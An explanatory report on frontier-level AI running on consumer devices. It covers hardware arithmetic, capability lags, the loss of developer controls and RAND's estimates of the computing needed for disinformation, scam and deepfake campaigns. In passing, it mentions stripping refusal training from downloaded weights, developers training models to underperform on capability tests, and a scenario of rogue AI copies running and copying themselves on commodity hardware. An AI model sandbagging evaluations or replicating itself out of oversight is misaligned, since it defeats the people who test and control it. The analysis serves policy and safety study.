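# Frontier-Level AI on Consumer Hardware: Consequences for Safety and Governance

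## What it means to run a capable model on your own machine

A local AI model runs on a computer its user owns, such as a gaming PC, a laptop or a phone, rather than on the servers of the company that made it. Most people use AI through a service like ChatGPT, which sends their text to a model in a data centre and returns its reply. A local model does all the computing on the user's device, so it works without an internet connection. Local models are weaker than the frontier, meaning the best performance of any model at a given date. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, a round-up by a research organisation that measures progress in AI, puts the delay before frontier performance reaches consumer hardware at less than a year.

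A language model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. To produce text, a program takes the words so far, runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions using the weights, and gets a guess at the next token (a word or a piece of one). It appends the token and starts again. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights over an enormous quantity of text until the guesses are good. After that, the weights stay fixed. The program that runs the model is short and freely available. Everything the model can do is in the weights, so anyone who has the file can run the model, copy it or train it further.

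*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the usual definitions of closed and open-weight models. A closed model has private weights, and people can use it only through interfaces its developer controls. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is closed, while GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is open-weight. "Open" refers only to the weights, and the developer may keep the training data private.

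Some open-weight models are free to download but far too large to run on any ordinary home computer. News coverage often treats "open" and "local" as the same thing. Whether a model counts as local depends on how much memory it needs and how fast the machine's memory is.

### How much memory a model needs

The size of the file follows from a single line of arithmetic:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

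Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 GB, more than any gaming card holds. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 different values, though a scale factor shared across each small block of weights recovers some of the lost precision. The 32-billion-parameter model then takes 16 GB, and a model with 320 billion parameters takes 160 GB. Quality drops a little at 4 bits and more below that. Chip makers now design for quantized models, and NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises the card's AI performance in a 4-bit format.

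Besides the weights, the program keeps a KV cache in memory. This is a set of numbers for every token of the conversation so far, stored to avoid computing them again. A model with 64 layers that keeps 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 16 bits each, needs about 262 kB per token, or 8.4 GB for a conversation of 32,000 tokens. With 16 GB of weights, the total is 24.4 GB.

The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, has 32 GB, so the 32-billion model fits with room to spare. The 320-billion model would need five such cards for its weights alone. Apple's laptops can hold more than one card can, because their graphics processors can use the computer's main memory. *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications* lists up to 128 GB for the version with the largest M5 Max chip, which is still less than the 160 GB needed for the larger model's weights. Storing those weights at 3 bits each would reduce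 them to 120 GB, leaving 8 GB for the operating system, the KV cache and everything else.

These are expensive examples of consumer hardware. The cheapest RTX 5090 on sale in Germany cost more than €5,200 in September 2026, against a list price of €2,099, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). By November, graphics cards in general were 35% more expensive than three months before, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which used the lowest in-stock prices in ten countries. Lower-end cards have much less memory. The RTX 5060 Ti comes with 8 or 16 GB, and the basic MacBook Pro also starts at 16 GB, which the 32-billion-parameter model would fill completely. Owners of these machines are limited to models of perhaps 8 to 20 billion parameters.

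### How fast it can run

Fitting in memory is one condition, and speed is another. In an ordinary ("dense") model the processor must use every weight once to produce one token. Its own on-chip memory holds only a sliver of the file: 18 MB on the graphics unit of Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 phone chip, for instance, against 16 GB of weights. So the processor fetches the whole file from main memory again for each token, and the speed of that traffic, the memory bandwidth, sets a ceiling:

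tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* lists a memory bandwidth of 1.79 TB/s for the gaming card. At that speed, a model that reads 16 GB from memory per token would generate about 112 tokens a second. Apple lists 614 GB/s for its 128 GB laptop. For the phone, Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 product brief* lists up to 24 GB of memory at up to 5,300 MHz but no bandwidth. Assuming a 64-bit connection between chip and memory, which is usual in phones of this class, the bandwidth would be about 85 GB/s.

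In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is divided into blocks called "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Memory must still hold all the weights, but the processor reads only the active ones. Lilly (2026), in *Qualcomm's NPU Upgrade Unlocks Massive 30B Parameter AI Models For Next-Gen Phones*, describes the case Qualcomm has in mind: a model with 30 billion parameters on the device and about 3 billion active per token. At 4 bits per weight, that means 15 GB stored and about 1.5 GB read per token.

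| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling, dense 32-billion model | Ceiling, 30-billion mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 1,790 GB/s | 112 tokens/s | 1,190 tokens/s |
| Laptop (MacBook Pro, M5 Max) | up to 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 38 tokens/s | 410 tokens/s |
| Phone (Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5) | up to 24 GB | about 85 GB/s | 5 tokens/s | 57 tokens/s |

People read English at roughly five tokens a second, so even the phone's ceiling for the dense model would just about keep up with a reader. Work that nobody reads as it happens needs more speed. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, might write 100,000 tokens on one job. At each device's ceiling for the dense model, that takes 15 minutes on the card, 43 minutes on the laptop and more than five hours on the phone.

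Real speeds usually fall below these figures. On the gaming card, the processor would reach the limit of its arithmetic speed well before 1,190 tokens a second. Long conversations also slow generation, because the processor reads the KV cache along with the weights. With the 8.4 GB cache from the example above, the card's ceiling for the dense model drops from 112 to about 73 tokens a second. Speculative decoding can beat the ceiling by having a tiny model guess several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in a single pass over its weights.

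The phone figure for the mixture of experts is the most doubtful. Few phones can spare 15 GB of memory for one program, so Qualcomm keeps some of the experts in flash storage and moves them into memory as the model needs them. Flash is much slower than memory, so generating a token takes longer when its experts are still in storage. Still, the trend toward running larger models on phones is clear enough. *The Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 is a giant upgrade* (Simons, 2026) reports that the most expensive of Qualcomm's newest phone chips, announced in September 2026, supports mixture-of-experts models of up to 30 billion parameters.

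The same design helps most on machines with plenty of memory but moderate bandwidth. A dense model of 200 billion parameters at 4 bits takes 100 GB and would fit on the large laptop, but it would run at no more than 6 tokens a second. If only a tenth of its parameters were active per token, the limit would be 61 tokens a second.

### What a developer can do on its own servers

When a model runs in the developer's data centre, every request passes through machines that the developer operates. That position allows it five kinds of control:

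- It can filter. A second program inspects requests and replies, and blocks, say, instructions for making a nerve agent before they leave the server.
- It can log what people ask, look for patterns across many conversations, and pass evidence to the police.
- It can ban an account.
- It can patch. When someone finds a phrasing that gets around the safeguards, the developer changes the model or the filters, and the fix applies to every user at once.
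- It can withdraw the model altogether.

Once someone downloads a model's weights and runs them on their own machine, the developer can no longer filter or log their requests or ban them, because it cannot see the requests and there is no account to close. The developer can publish a corrected version and delete its own copy of the old one, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's disks, so anyone who prefers the flawed version can keep using it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, "no lab can enforce a guardrail" once the weights are downloaded. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer can enforce it only against people it can identify.

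A downloaded model keeps one safeguard, its training to refuse dangerous requests, because the effects of that training are stored in the weights. But anyone who has the weights can alter them to remove the refusals, and such "uncensored" models circulate openly. This is part of what The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* means when it describes the safeguards of open models as easy to bypass because no one controls access.

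The freedom to alter a model is also much of the reason for publishing its weights. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) lists as advantages that users can modify the models for their own needs and collaborate on them more easily. Running a model locally also protects privacy, which Qualcomm uses as a selling point for its phone chips. A doctor who summarises patient notes with a model on her own laptop does not send them to anyone. But the developer cannot see how she or a fraudster uses the model, and no setting on the model can keep her use private while exposing the fraudster's.

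Running an open-weight model in the cloud is a middle case between using a closed model and running one locally. Someone without a machine that can run a 320-billion-parameter open-weight model can rent the hardware from a cloud company. The developer is then not involved, but the cloud company knows who is paying and can end the contract. No such company is involved when a model runs on the user's own gaming card, which is why the distinction between open-weight and local matters so much for what follows.

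### The argument in four steps

The case for worrying about local models runs like this:

1. Capability per parameter rises. A model of a given size that a developer trains next year will be able to do more than one of the same size today.
2. Hazardous levels of capability, such as the skill to break into a company's network, therefore reach local machines some time after they first appear at the frontier.
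3. Neither the developer's controls nor the laws that start at a compute threshold reach a local model.
4. So misuse becomes harder to prevent.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which legal duties apply to the developer. It matters in step 3 because small models generally take less computation to train than large ones, and because the computation needed for any given ability keeps falling. Epoch AI's *capabilities index* puts the fall at a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a model with the same ability would take about a thirty-sixth as much computation to train after two years, so it could fall below a fixed threshold without being any less dangerous. Training computation is separate from the parameter count in step 1, which determines whether a model fits on a card, and a large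 model can take less computation to train than a small one.

Step 2 also requires more than step 1. Someone has to train a small model to the hazardous level and then publish its weights, and people have to be able to afford the hardware. Progress in small models comes partly from distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs, so advances in frontier models help small ones improve.

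Versions of this conclusion already appear in policy debate. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was speeding up cyberattacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Mythos is a closed model from Anthropic), Uren (2026) interpreted the warning to mean that the agencies believe nobody can still limit AI's offensive hacking abilities to well-meaning people. His interpretation concerns open-weight models in general, including those too large for a home computer.

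Ten cases bear on the four steps. Epoch AI's measurements of the capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a level of capability and a model on a gaming card matching it, test steps 1 and 2. Two more cases bear on step 2. RAND, a research organisation, simulated campaigns of harm on consumer chips. The speed arithmetic above matters there because a machine may run a capable model and still produce too little output to do much damage. The hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and its successor GLM-5.3 show what downloadable models can already do, but not how much of that ability has reached models that run on consumer hardware.

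Step 3 can fail in several ways. The Deep Ignorance experiment tested whether leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data builds a safeguard into the weights that survives alteration. EU and US law show where the compute thresholds lie and which models they miss. Even if neither the developer's safeguard nor the threshold works, someone else may hold a control point, a place in the chain from training to harm where they can still refuse, check or stop. Hugging Face, the website where most people download weights, is an obvious candidate. The user's device is another, and Apple's abandoned plan to scan photos on iPhones is the best-known attempt to put a check there.

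The remaining cases concern step 4. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it argued from marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools, models and information allow. If that harm is small, misuse may be hard to prevent yet no worse than before. Printable gun files and pirated music are older examples of files that authorities could not recall, and there are decades of experience with what they tried instead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, modelled a rogue AI population, which the four steps leave out. In this scenario, many copies of a system run, pay for and copy themselves on commodity hardware, with no human misuser.

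## How long frontier performance takes to reach a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models able to fit on one top gaming card performed about as well as frontier models had 6 to 12 months earlier. That estimate is the main evidence for the first two steps of the argument, that models of a given size keep improving and that frontier abilities therefore reach home machines after a delay.

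### Which models fit on one card

Epoch limited model size to what fits on Nvidia's top gaming card of each generation, which it set at 28 billion parameters in the RTX 4090 period and 40 billion in the RTX 5090 period. Both limits assume 4-bit weights, which Epoch estimates take 0.54 bytes per parameter in practice. Epoch also allows 6.6 GiB for the KV cache of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 GiB for the software running the model (a GiB is about 1.07 GB). The RTX 4090's 24 GB equals 22.4 GiB, so 13.8 GiB remain for weights, enough for about 27 billion parameters. The same calculation for the RTX 5090 gives about 40 billion.

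Longer conversations leave much less room for the model. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and Epoch notes that their outputs can average 20,000 tokens. The cache would then take 15 GiB, leaving room on the RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion parameters. However, Epoch counted only models that fit entirely in the card's memory. An owner who accepts slower or poorer output can run a larger model by keeping part of it in the computer's main memory or quantizing below 4 bits, which Epoch expects would shorten the lag modestly.

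### The lag on four measures

Epoch compared models on four measures. GPQA Diamond asks multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro does the same across many academic subjects. On the website LM Arena, people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and the votes produce an Elo rating, as in chess. The Intelligence Index is a composite score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In 2025 it included GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so three of the four measures overlap.

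For each measure, Epoch fitted one straight line to the scores of the best models that fit on a gaming card, by release date, and another to those of frontier models, then averaged the time between the lines. The table below compares those averages with a single case. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a frontier model, in June 2024, and Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open-weight reasoning model, that November.

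| Measure | Average lag | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | QwQ-32B-Preview | First model of at most 40 billion parameters to match Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months | 54% | 56% | QwQ-32B-Preview, after 5.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months | 75% | 65% | QwQ-32B, after 8.5 months |
| Intelligence Index | 6.3 months | 29 | 32 | QwQ-32B-Preview, after 5.3 months |
| LM Arena Elo | 12.4 months | 1,340 | 1,169 | Gemma 3 27B, after 8.7 months |

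On the science questions, a downloadable model caught up with Claude in just over five months. The same model was ten points behind on MMLU-Pro, and its Elo rating was 171 points lower, which means voters would prefer Claude's answer about 73% of the time. Alibaba's finished QwQ-32B and Google's Gemma 3 27B closed those two gaps in March 2025. The lag behind this one Claude model ranged from five to nearly nine months, depending on the test.

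QwQ-32B-Preview, the model in the November match, has about 33 billion parameters. That is more than Epoch's limit for the RTX 4090, and Nvidia did not start selling the RTX 5090 until January 2025. But Microsoft's Phi-4, with 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond two weeks after the November match, so the stricter size limit would have added little to the lag.

The study also supports step 1 directly. Gemma 2 27B scored 36% on GPQA Diamond in June 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which is nearly the same size, scored 74% in July 2025. A community article on Hugging Face, *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), found a similar rise on Apple's most expensive laptop, whose memory stayed at 128 GB. The best model that fits on it scored 10 on the Intelligence Index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. The scores in between are less reliable, since the article lists a model scoring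 14 as the best of March 2025 when one scoring 16 was already available.

### Why larger open-weight models catch up sooner

The lag is shorter when open-weight models of any size are counted. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the frontier by an average of three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January, with a gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

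Memory explains most of the difference. The best open-weight models are very large. GLM-5.2, for example, has 753 billion parameters and would fill twelve RTX 5090s at 4 bits per parameter. Matching a frontier model at that size takes enough training computation and good methods. Doing so with 30 billion parameters takes longer because developers must also fit the ability into a file one twenty-fifth the size, through distillation and better training.

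Some of the difference comes from the method. In the May analysis, Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier frontier model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled comparisons. Requiring a strictly higher score would have made the lag six months instead of four. An older Epoch estimate for open-weight models of any size, which used a different method, was 5 to 22 months. The difference between two published lags is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size.

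In late April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), GPT-5.5 led the Intelligence Index with 60 points, and the best open-weight models had 54. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, which needs 15 GB at 4 bits and so fits on a gaming card, had 46. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported scores on the same version of the index of 51 for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro, released that November. The large open-weight models had therefore passed the frontier of little more than four months earlier, while Qwen3.6 27B was still two points below the Google model released five months earlier.

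The lag for card-sized models is also the relevant one for laptops. Most laptops have less memory than an RTX 5090, and even the 128 GB laptop gained very little from its extra memory. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes how a volunteer fit the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Flash into 81 GB by storing most of its weights at about 2 bits. Before that compression, the model scored 47, one point above Qwen3.6 27B. Owners of basic 16 GB machines should expect a somewhat longer lag than card owners, although model size is an imperfect guide to performance. In April 2025, Microsoft's 15-billion-parameter Phi 4 Reasoning Plus beat Alibaba's Qwen3 32B on GPQA Diamond by 69% to 67%.

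### Tuning to benchmarks, and models that stay private

Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer than the measured one. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, a model small enough for a phone, may be an example. In Epoch's data, it scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, about the same as models four to eight times its size, but its 52% on MMLU-Pro was some 20 points below theirs. Heavy training on science questions like those in GPQA could explain the gap, but so could a small model's weaker memory for facts, which MMLU-Pro tests more widely.

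Open-weight models lag further behind on benchmarks whose questions developers cannot see. In 2026 the best open-weight models of any size were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed models on eight private benchmarks, and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. The lag runs from the day a closed model first reached a given score to the day an open-weight model did. The private figure may be too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores. Some closed developers have also had access to nominally private questions.

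Nobody has made the same split for card-sized models. If tuning inflates their scores to the same degree, Epoch's three lags of 6 to 7 months on public tests grow by a factor of about 1.8, to 11 to 13 months. That is close to the 12.4-month lag on LM Arena, which has no fixed list of questions to train on. The agreement may be a coincidence, since a developer can also tune a model's style to please voters. Still, about a year seems a better estimate of the lag for card-sized models than six months.

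Quantization adds slightly to the lag. Epoch assumed 4-bit weights when deciding which models fit, but most of its scores come from tests at full precision. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* puts the loss from 4-bit storage at 1 to 3 points on the Intelligence Index. The frontier gained 9 points on that index between December 2025 and April 2026, and at that rate the loss adds about two to six weeks.

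Closed laboratories also hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons, and a lag measured from public release leaves out this time. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so the lag for any model that later matched o3 is nearly four months longer when counted from the announcement. An estimate of how long a government or laboratory has to prepare after first seeing an ability should include this period as well as the published lag.

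### Models of 2026 and long tasks

Epoch AI does not appear to have repeated its consumer-card study, and none of the ten newest entries in its *Data Insights*, which run to 18 November 2026, updates it. The scores it published in May allow a rough check. Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which would take about 19 GB at 4 bits, dates from February 2026 and scored 144.9 on the Capabilities Index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from a year earlier, scored 142.0, and o3, from ten months earlier, scored 147.3. The lag was therefore 10 to 12 months by the central estimates. The Qwen model's margin of error, 141 to 151, also covers the score of GPT-5, which was less than seven months old at the time.

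Newer models look stronger still. Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, scores 52 on a later version of the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that this matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point below GLM-5.2, a model 28 times its size. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that a single RTX 5090 would be able to run a model of GLM-5.2's class in roughly 18 months. By index score alone, Qwen3.8 27B nearly met that forecast in August.

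That version of the index does not show whether the two models are nearly equal at long tasks. It includes agentic tests, in which a model works in a computer's command line, does professional office work or handles a bank's customer requests. But it averages them with science questions and tests of recall, so a strong result on one part can offset a weak one on another. No published test appears to measure how long a task a current model of about 30 billion parameters can finish unaided on a consumer card, or how long a task a phone model can finish.

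The gap is serious because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. Two models whose scores on short questions differ by a few points could therefore perform very differently as agents.

One user's experience points the same way, though it predates Qwen3.8. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) described running Qwen models of 27 and 35 billion parameters in his small software company. His RTX 6000 Pro paid for itself within two or three months, but it is a workstation card with far more memory than a gaming card. He could not trust the models unsupervised because they fell into endless loops and made things up, especially when he quantized them to fit a consumer card.

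Speed is another limit. Qwen3.8 27B wrote 160 million tokens to complete the index's tests, against a median of 43 million for comparable models. An RTX 5090 running a 15 GB file can write at most about 119 tokens a second, so it would need more than two weeks to write that much, working on one task at a time. Some users can trade quality for speed. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the older Qwen3.5 27B used a quarter of the tokens and lost only 5 points when it answered without a long chain of reasoning.

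### Phones

The venture investor Tunguz claimed in April 2026 that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matched GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o's release. The claim rests on old tests with brief, checkable answers, such as grade-school arithmetic problems and short programming exercises. He also calculated a 450-fold reduction in size, using a parameter count for GPT-4o that OpenAI has never published.

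Phone-sized models may have reached frontier performance on such tests even earlier. In the table that Epoch AI published with its consumer-card study, GPT-4o scores 49% on GPQA Diamond, 74% on MMLU-Pro and 30 on the Intelligence Index. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from its much larger R1 matched or beat all three scores in May 2025, a year after GPT-4o's release. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, it takes up little more than 4 GB.

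Models that fit on a gaming card do less well on harder tests. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) reported a score of 11 for a Chinese mixture-of-experts model that would take about 7.5 GB at 4 bits. A 36-billion-parameter model with 4 billion active scored 14. These scores cannot be compared with Qwen3.8's 52 because the index has since changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it now consists mostly of newer tests, and GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are listed as legacy evaluations.

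MiniCPM5 wrote an average of 84,000 tokens per task. The bandwidth calculation for the Snapdragon phone chip puts its maximum speed at about 61 tokens a second, so an average task would take at least 23 minutes. A phone can do that much work, but there is no good measurement of how far its results are behind the frontier.

### What a lag predicts about a dangerous ability

Suppose that in January 2027 a frontier model becomes the first able to break into a well-defended company network. An average lag of 6 to 12 months suggests that models on gaming cards will reach the same general level between July 2027 and January 2028. Whether they can also break into the network depends on several things that the average doesn't include.

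Some abilities reach open-weight models sooner than others. Epoch's *Data Insights* puts the lag of open-weight models at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, compared with four months for general ability in May. The lag depends largely on what developers choose to train. Hacking ability may reach small models early because it draws on coding skill, which every developer wants its models to have. Detailed knowledge of pathogens has a smaller market, and a developer can leave it out of the training data.

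Small models also recall fewer facts. Artificial Analysis reported that Qwen3.8 27B scored −6 on a recall test that rewards correct answers and penalizes false ones, which means its penalties outweighed its rewards. Abilities that depend on obscure knowledge should therefore reach a gaming card later than those that depend on reasoning. A user can close part of that gap by giving the model the right documents.

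Finally, the lag measures how far local models trail a moving frontier, but their danger depends on their absolute capability. A local model that is a year behind is harmless only if the frontier model of a year ago was. If frontier progress doubled in speed, local models could fall further behind and still become capable of serious damage.

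## RAND's simulation of harm campaigns on consumer chips

Some kinds of harm don't require a frontier model. A fake social media post or scam email takes little skill to write, and a campaign mainly needs thousands of them. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) of RAND estimates how much computing such campaigns take. He argues that small models, which he defines as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, leave a serious gap in rules based on computing power. That limit is roughly what fits on a gaming card.

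### The same score from a smaller model

Puri first measured how fast the model size needed for a given ability is falling. He downloaded results for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. For each date, he took the models that beat a certain average and recorded their 25th-percentile size, which is less sensitive to outliers than the smallest size. For an average score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. After a tenfold fall, an ability that needed a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes 35 GB at 4 bits and is too big for an RTX 5090, needs only a 7-billion-parameter model, which takes 3.5 GB and fits on a phone.

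The year is roughly 2024 to 2025. The best model on the leaderboard scored 52%, so 35% was a middling result even then. Puri also acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to these tests, which could exaggerate the fall. Epoch AI's lag estimates are a better guide to when a frontier ability reaches a gaming card. Puri's data are more useful for older abilities, because those keep moving to cheaper machines.

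### From past campaigns to computing loads

Puri based the simulated campaigns on real ones to keep them realistic in size. In 2015, criminals impersonated employees of Ubiquiti, a maker of network equipment, and obtained more than $46 million in fraudulent transfers. Around the Brexit referendum, 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets in two weeks. DeepNude, an app from 2019, turned photos of clothed people into fake nudes, which extortionists use to threaten victims. Puri also modelled phone scams that imitate the voice of someone the victim knows.

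He broke each campaign into the texts, images and speech a model would have to generate. He then measured how many operations and how much memory traffic each task needed on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2017. The speed an attacker needs is the total divided by the time available:

required speed = work for all texts, images and speech ÷ time available

The length of a post and the size of model an attacker would choose are uncertain, so Puri ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It drew a random value for each unknown from a plausible range, calculated the required speed, and repeated this many times. Puri took the middle 95% of the results, then multiplied the upper end by ten to allow for work he had not modelled, such as background research on a target, and divided the lower end by ten to allow for more efficient software.

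| Campaign | Range simulated | Highest speed needed, before the tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation posts | 50,000–100,000 posts over 15–30 days | 8 tokens/s |
| Spear-phishing (scam emails aimed at particular people) | 2,500–25,000 emails over 15–30 days | 10 tokens/s |
| Voice cloning | one spoken reply within 1–2 seconds | 30 tokens/s |
| Fake nude images | 75,000–150,000 images over 50–100 days | one image every 29 seconds |

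The last column is calculated from the top of Puri's ranges. For the posts, 100,000 texts of 100 tokens each come to 10 million tokens. Spread over 15 days, or about 1.3 million seconds, that is just under 8 tokens a second.

Puri found that a single V100, or Apple's M2 Ultra desktop chip, could handle a large part of every campaign's range. Ten V100s, which he priced at a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover the upper bound of every campaign. The gaming card does better still, with a ceiling of 112 tokens a second for a dense 32-billion-parameter model. At that speed, it could write all 10 million tokens in about 25 hours. Even with the tenfold margin, the posts need 77 tokens a second and the emails 96.

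Voice cloning is harder because a live call requires fast replies. The required 30 tokens a second is close to the large laptop's maximum of 38, and speech recognition and speech synthesis take additional time. The tenfold margin raises the requirement to 300, which the gaming card can reach only with a much smaller model.

Puri's measurements also don't account for whether a model fits in memory. His largest models would not fit on a V100, which holds at most 32 GB, at the 16 bits per weight he used. They would fit at 4 bits, so the omission does little to weaken his conclusion.

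### Why a lower compute limit would not stop the campaigns

Governments could respond by tightening existing limits, for example by extending export controls to weaker chips or requiring cloud companies to report smaller jobs. To test this, Puri estimated the computation in five ordinary workloads, which the table below compares with the disinformation campaign. The estimate for the campaign uses the rule of thumb that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. In the smallest version, a 2-billion-parameter model writes 2.5 million tokens, which takes 10,000 TFLOP (a TFLOP is a trillion operations). In the largest, a 30-billion-parameter model writes 10 million tokens, which takes 600,000 TFLOP.

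| Workload | TFLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10–100 |
| Screening a day's email for 1,000 employees | 100–1,000 |
| Recognising objects during 4 hours of autonomous driving | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
| Training one advertising recommendation model | 1–10 million |
| Disinformation campaign | 10,000–600,000 |

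Puri writes that each of the five workloads needs more computation than any of the campaigns. His figures contradict this for the call centre and the email filter, which need less than the smallest disinformation campaign. The email estimate is also too low, because 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each make 10 million tokens, not the 800,000 Puri gives. With the correct count, the filter needs about 10,000 TFLOP, which is still only the bottom of the disinformation campaign's range.

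His argument holds despite the error. A limit can separate harmful work from ordinary work only if the harmful work needs more computation, and here the amounts overlap. Any limit that allows a company to train its advertising model also allows the largest disinformation campaign. A limit low enough to stop the smallest campaign would also stop the advertiser and the protein researchers, and probably the developers of autonomous cars.

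A rule that flagged 600,000 TFLOP of computation would also catch gamers, because an RTX 5090 running at full speed, roughly 105 TFLOP a second, gets through that much in about an hour and a half. Criminologists also run jobs similar to those in a harm campaign. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a local 20-billion-parameter model to sort 97,895 discussions from cybercrime forums, which took four days.

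The campaign figures are for running a model, but legal compute thresholds apply to training, and Puri did not estimate the training compute of the small models in his campaigns. His comparison is therefore strong evidence against controlling misuse by restricting chips or metering their use, but weaker evidence about training thresholds. He grants that compute limits would still hinder harms that grow with computing power, such as mass surveillance.

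Puri would rather see regulators test what models can do, whatever their size, and help institutions withstand attacks. He admits that such tests go out of date quickly and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them.

### Are small models good enough?

The simulation assumes that a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters can write a convincing post or carry on a scam call. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved this. He cites an experiment in which open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In other studies, people correctly judged fake faces and synthetic voices only about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and the models that made those fakes had far fewer than 7 billion parameters. His evidence on spear-phishing is weaker because it comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model. Local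 models have since matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on general benchmarks, but that is only indirect evidence of how well they write scam emails.

*An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, from Britain's AISI, supports Puri on model size. It reports more than 20,000 evaluations of 14 text models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Larger models did not give consistently more help, but uncensored open-weight models did, and they produced almost all of the 5 to 7% of answers that looked ready to use or showed specialist insight. A criminal therefore seems to gain more from a small uncensored model than from a large one that refuses.

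The same test also gives reason not to expect much from either. In it, 88.5% of the answers scored low on whether a criminal could act on them, and 67.5% added little to a basic web search. AISI tested only text, so its results do not cover cloned voices or fake images, which most people could not make themselves.

Small models also make mistakes that matter when nobody checks their work. About 80% of the forum discussions that Hughes and colleagues' local model marked as relevant were relevant, but when asked to sort the relevant ones into four categories, it chose the wrong category almost every time. A scammer who can throw away bad output may tolerate such errors more easily than a researcher can.

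### What limits a campaign

Puri's Ubiquiti simulation assumes that the attackers already control the company email accounts. Getting those accounts and moving $46 million afterwards were both large parts of the crime. The criminals did both in 2015, and wrote the emails, without a language model. Hughes and colleagues describe administration, customer management and "cashing out" as a main barrier to growth for many kinds of cybercrime.

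Influence operations are limited mainly by the size of the audience they can reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish reports on covert online campaigns. According to those reports, 300 people worked on such operations in one province, and one unit made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts received more than 300 shares or comments. The unit's post count is within the range Puri took from the Brexit campaign. He describes that campaign as "thought to have influenced" a major political event but doesn't estimate how many votes it changed.

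In a Russian case from the same OpenAI report, one prompt produced seven tweets, six of which OpenAI found on different accounts. The tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while the one from an account with 827 followers got 57. The sample is small, but the same model wrote all the tweets from the same prompt, so the difference in reach probably came from the accounts.

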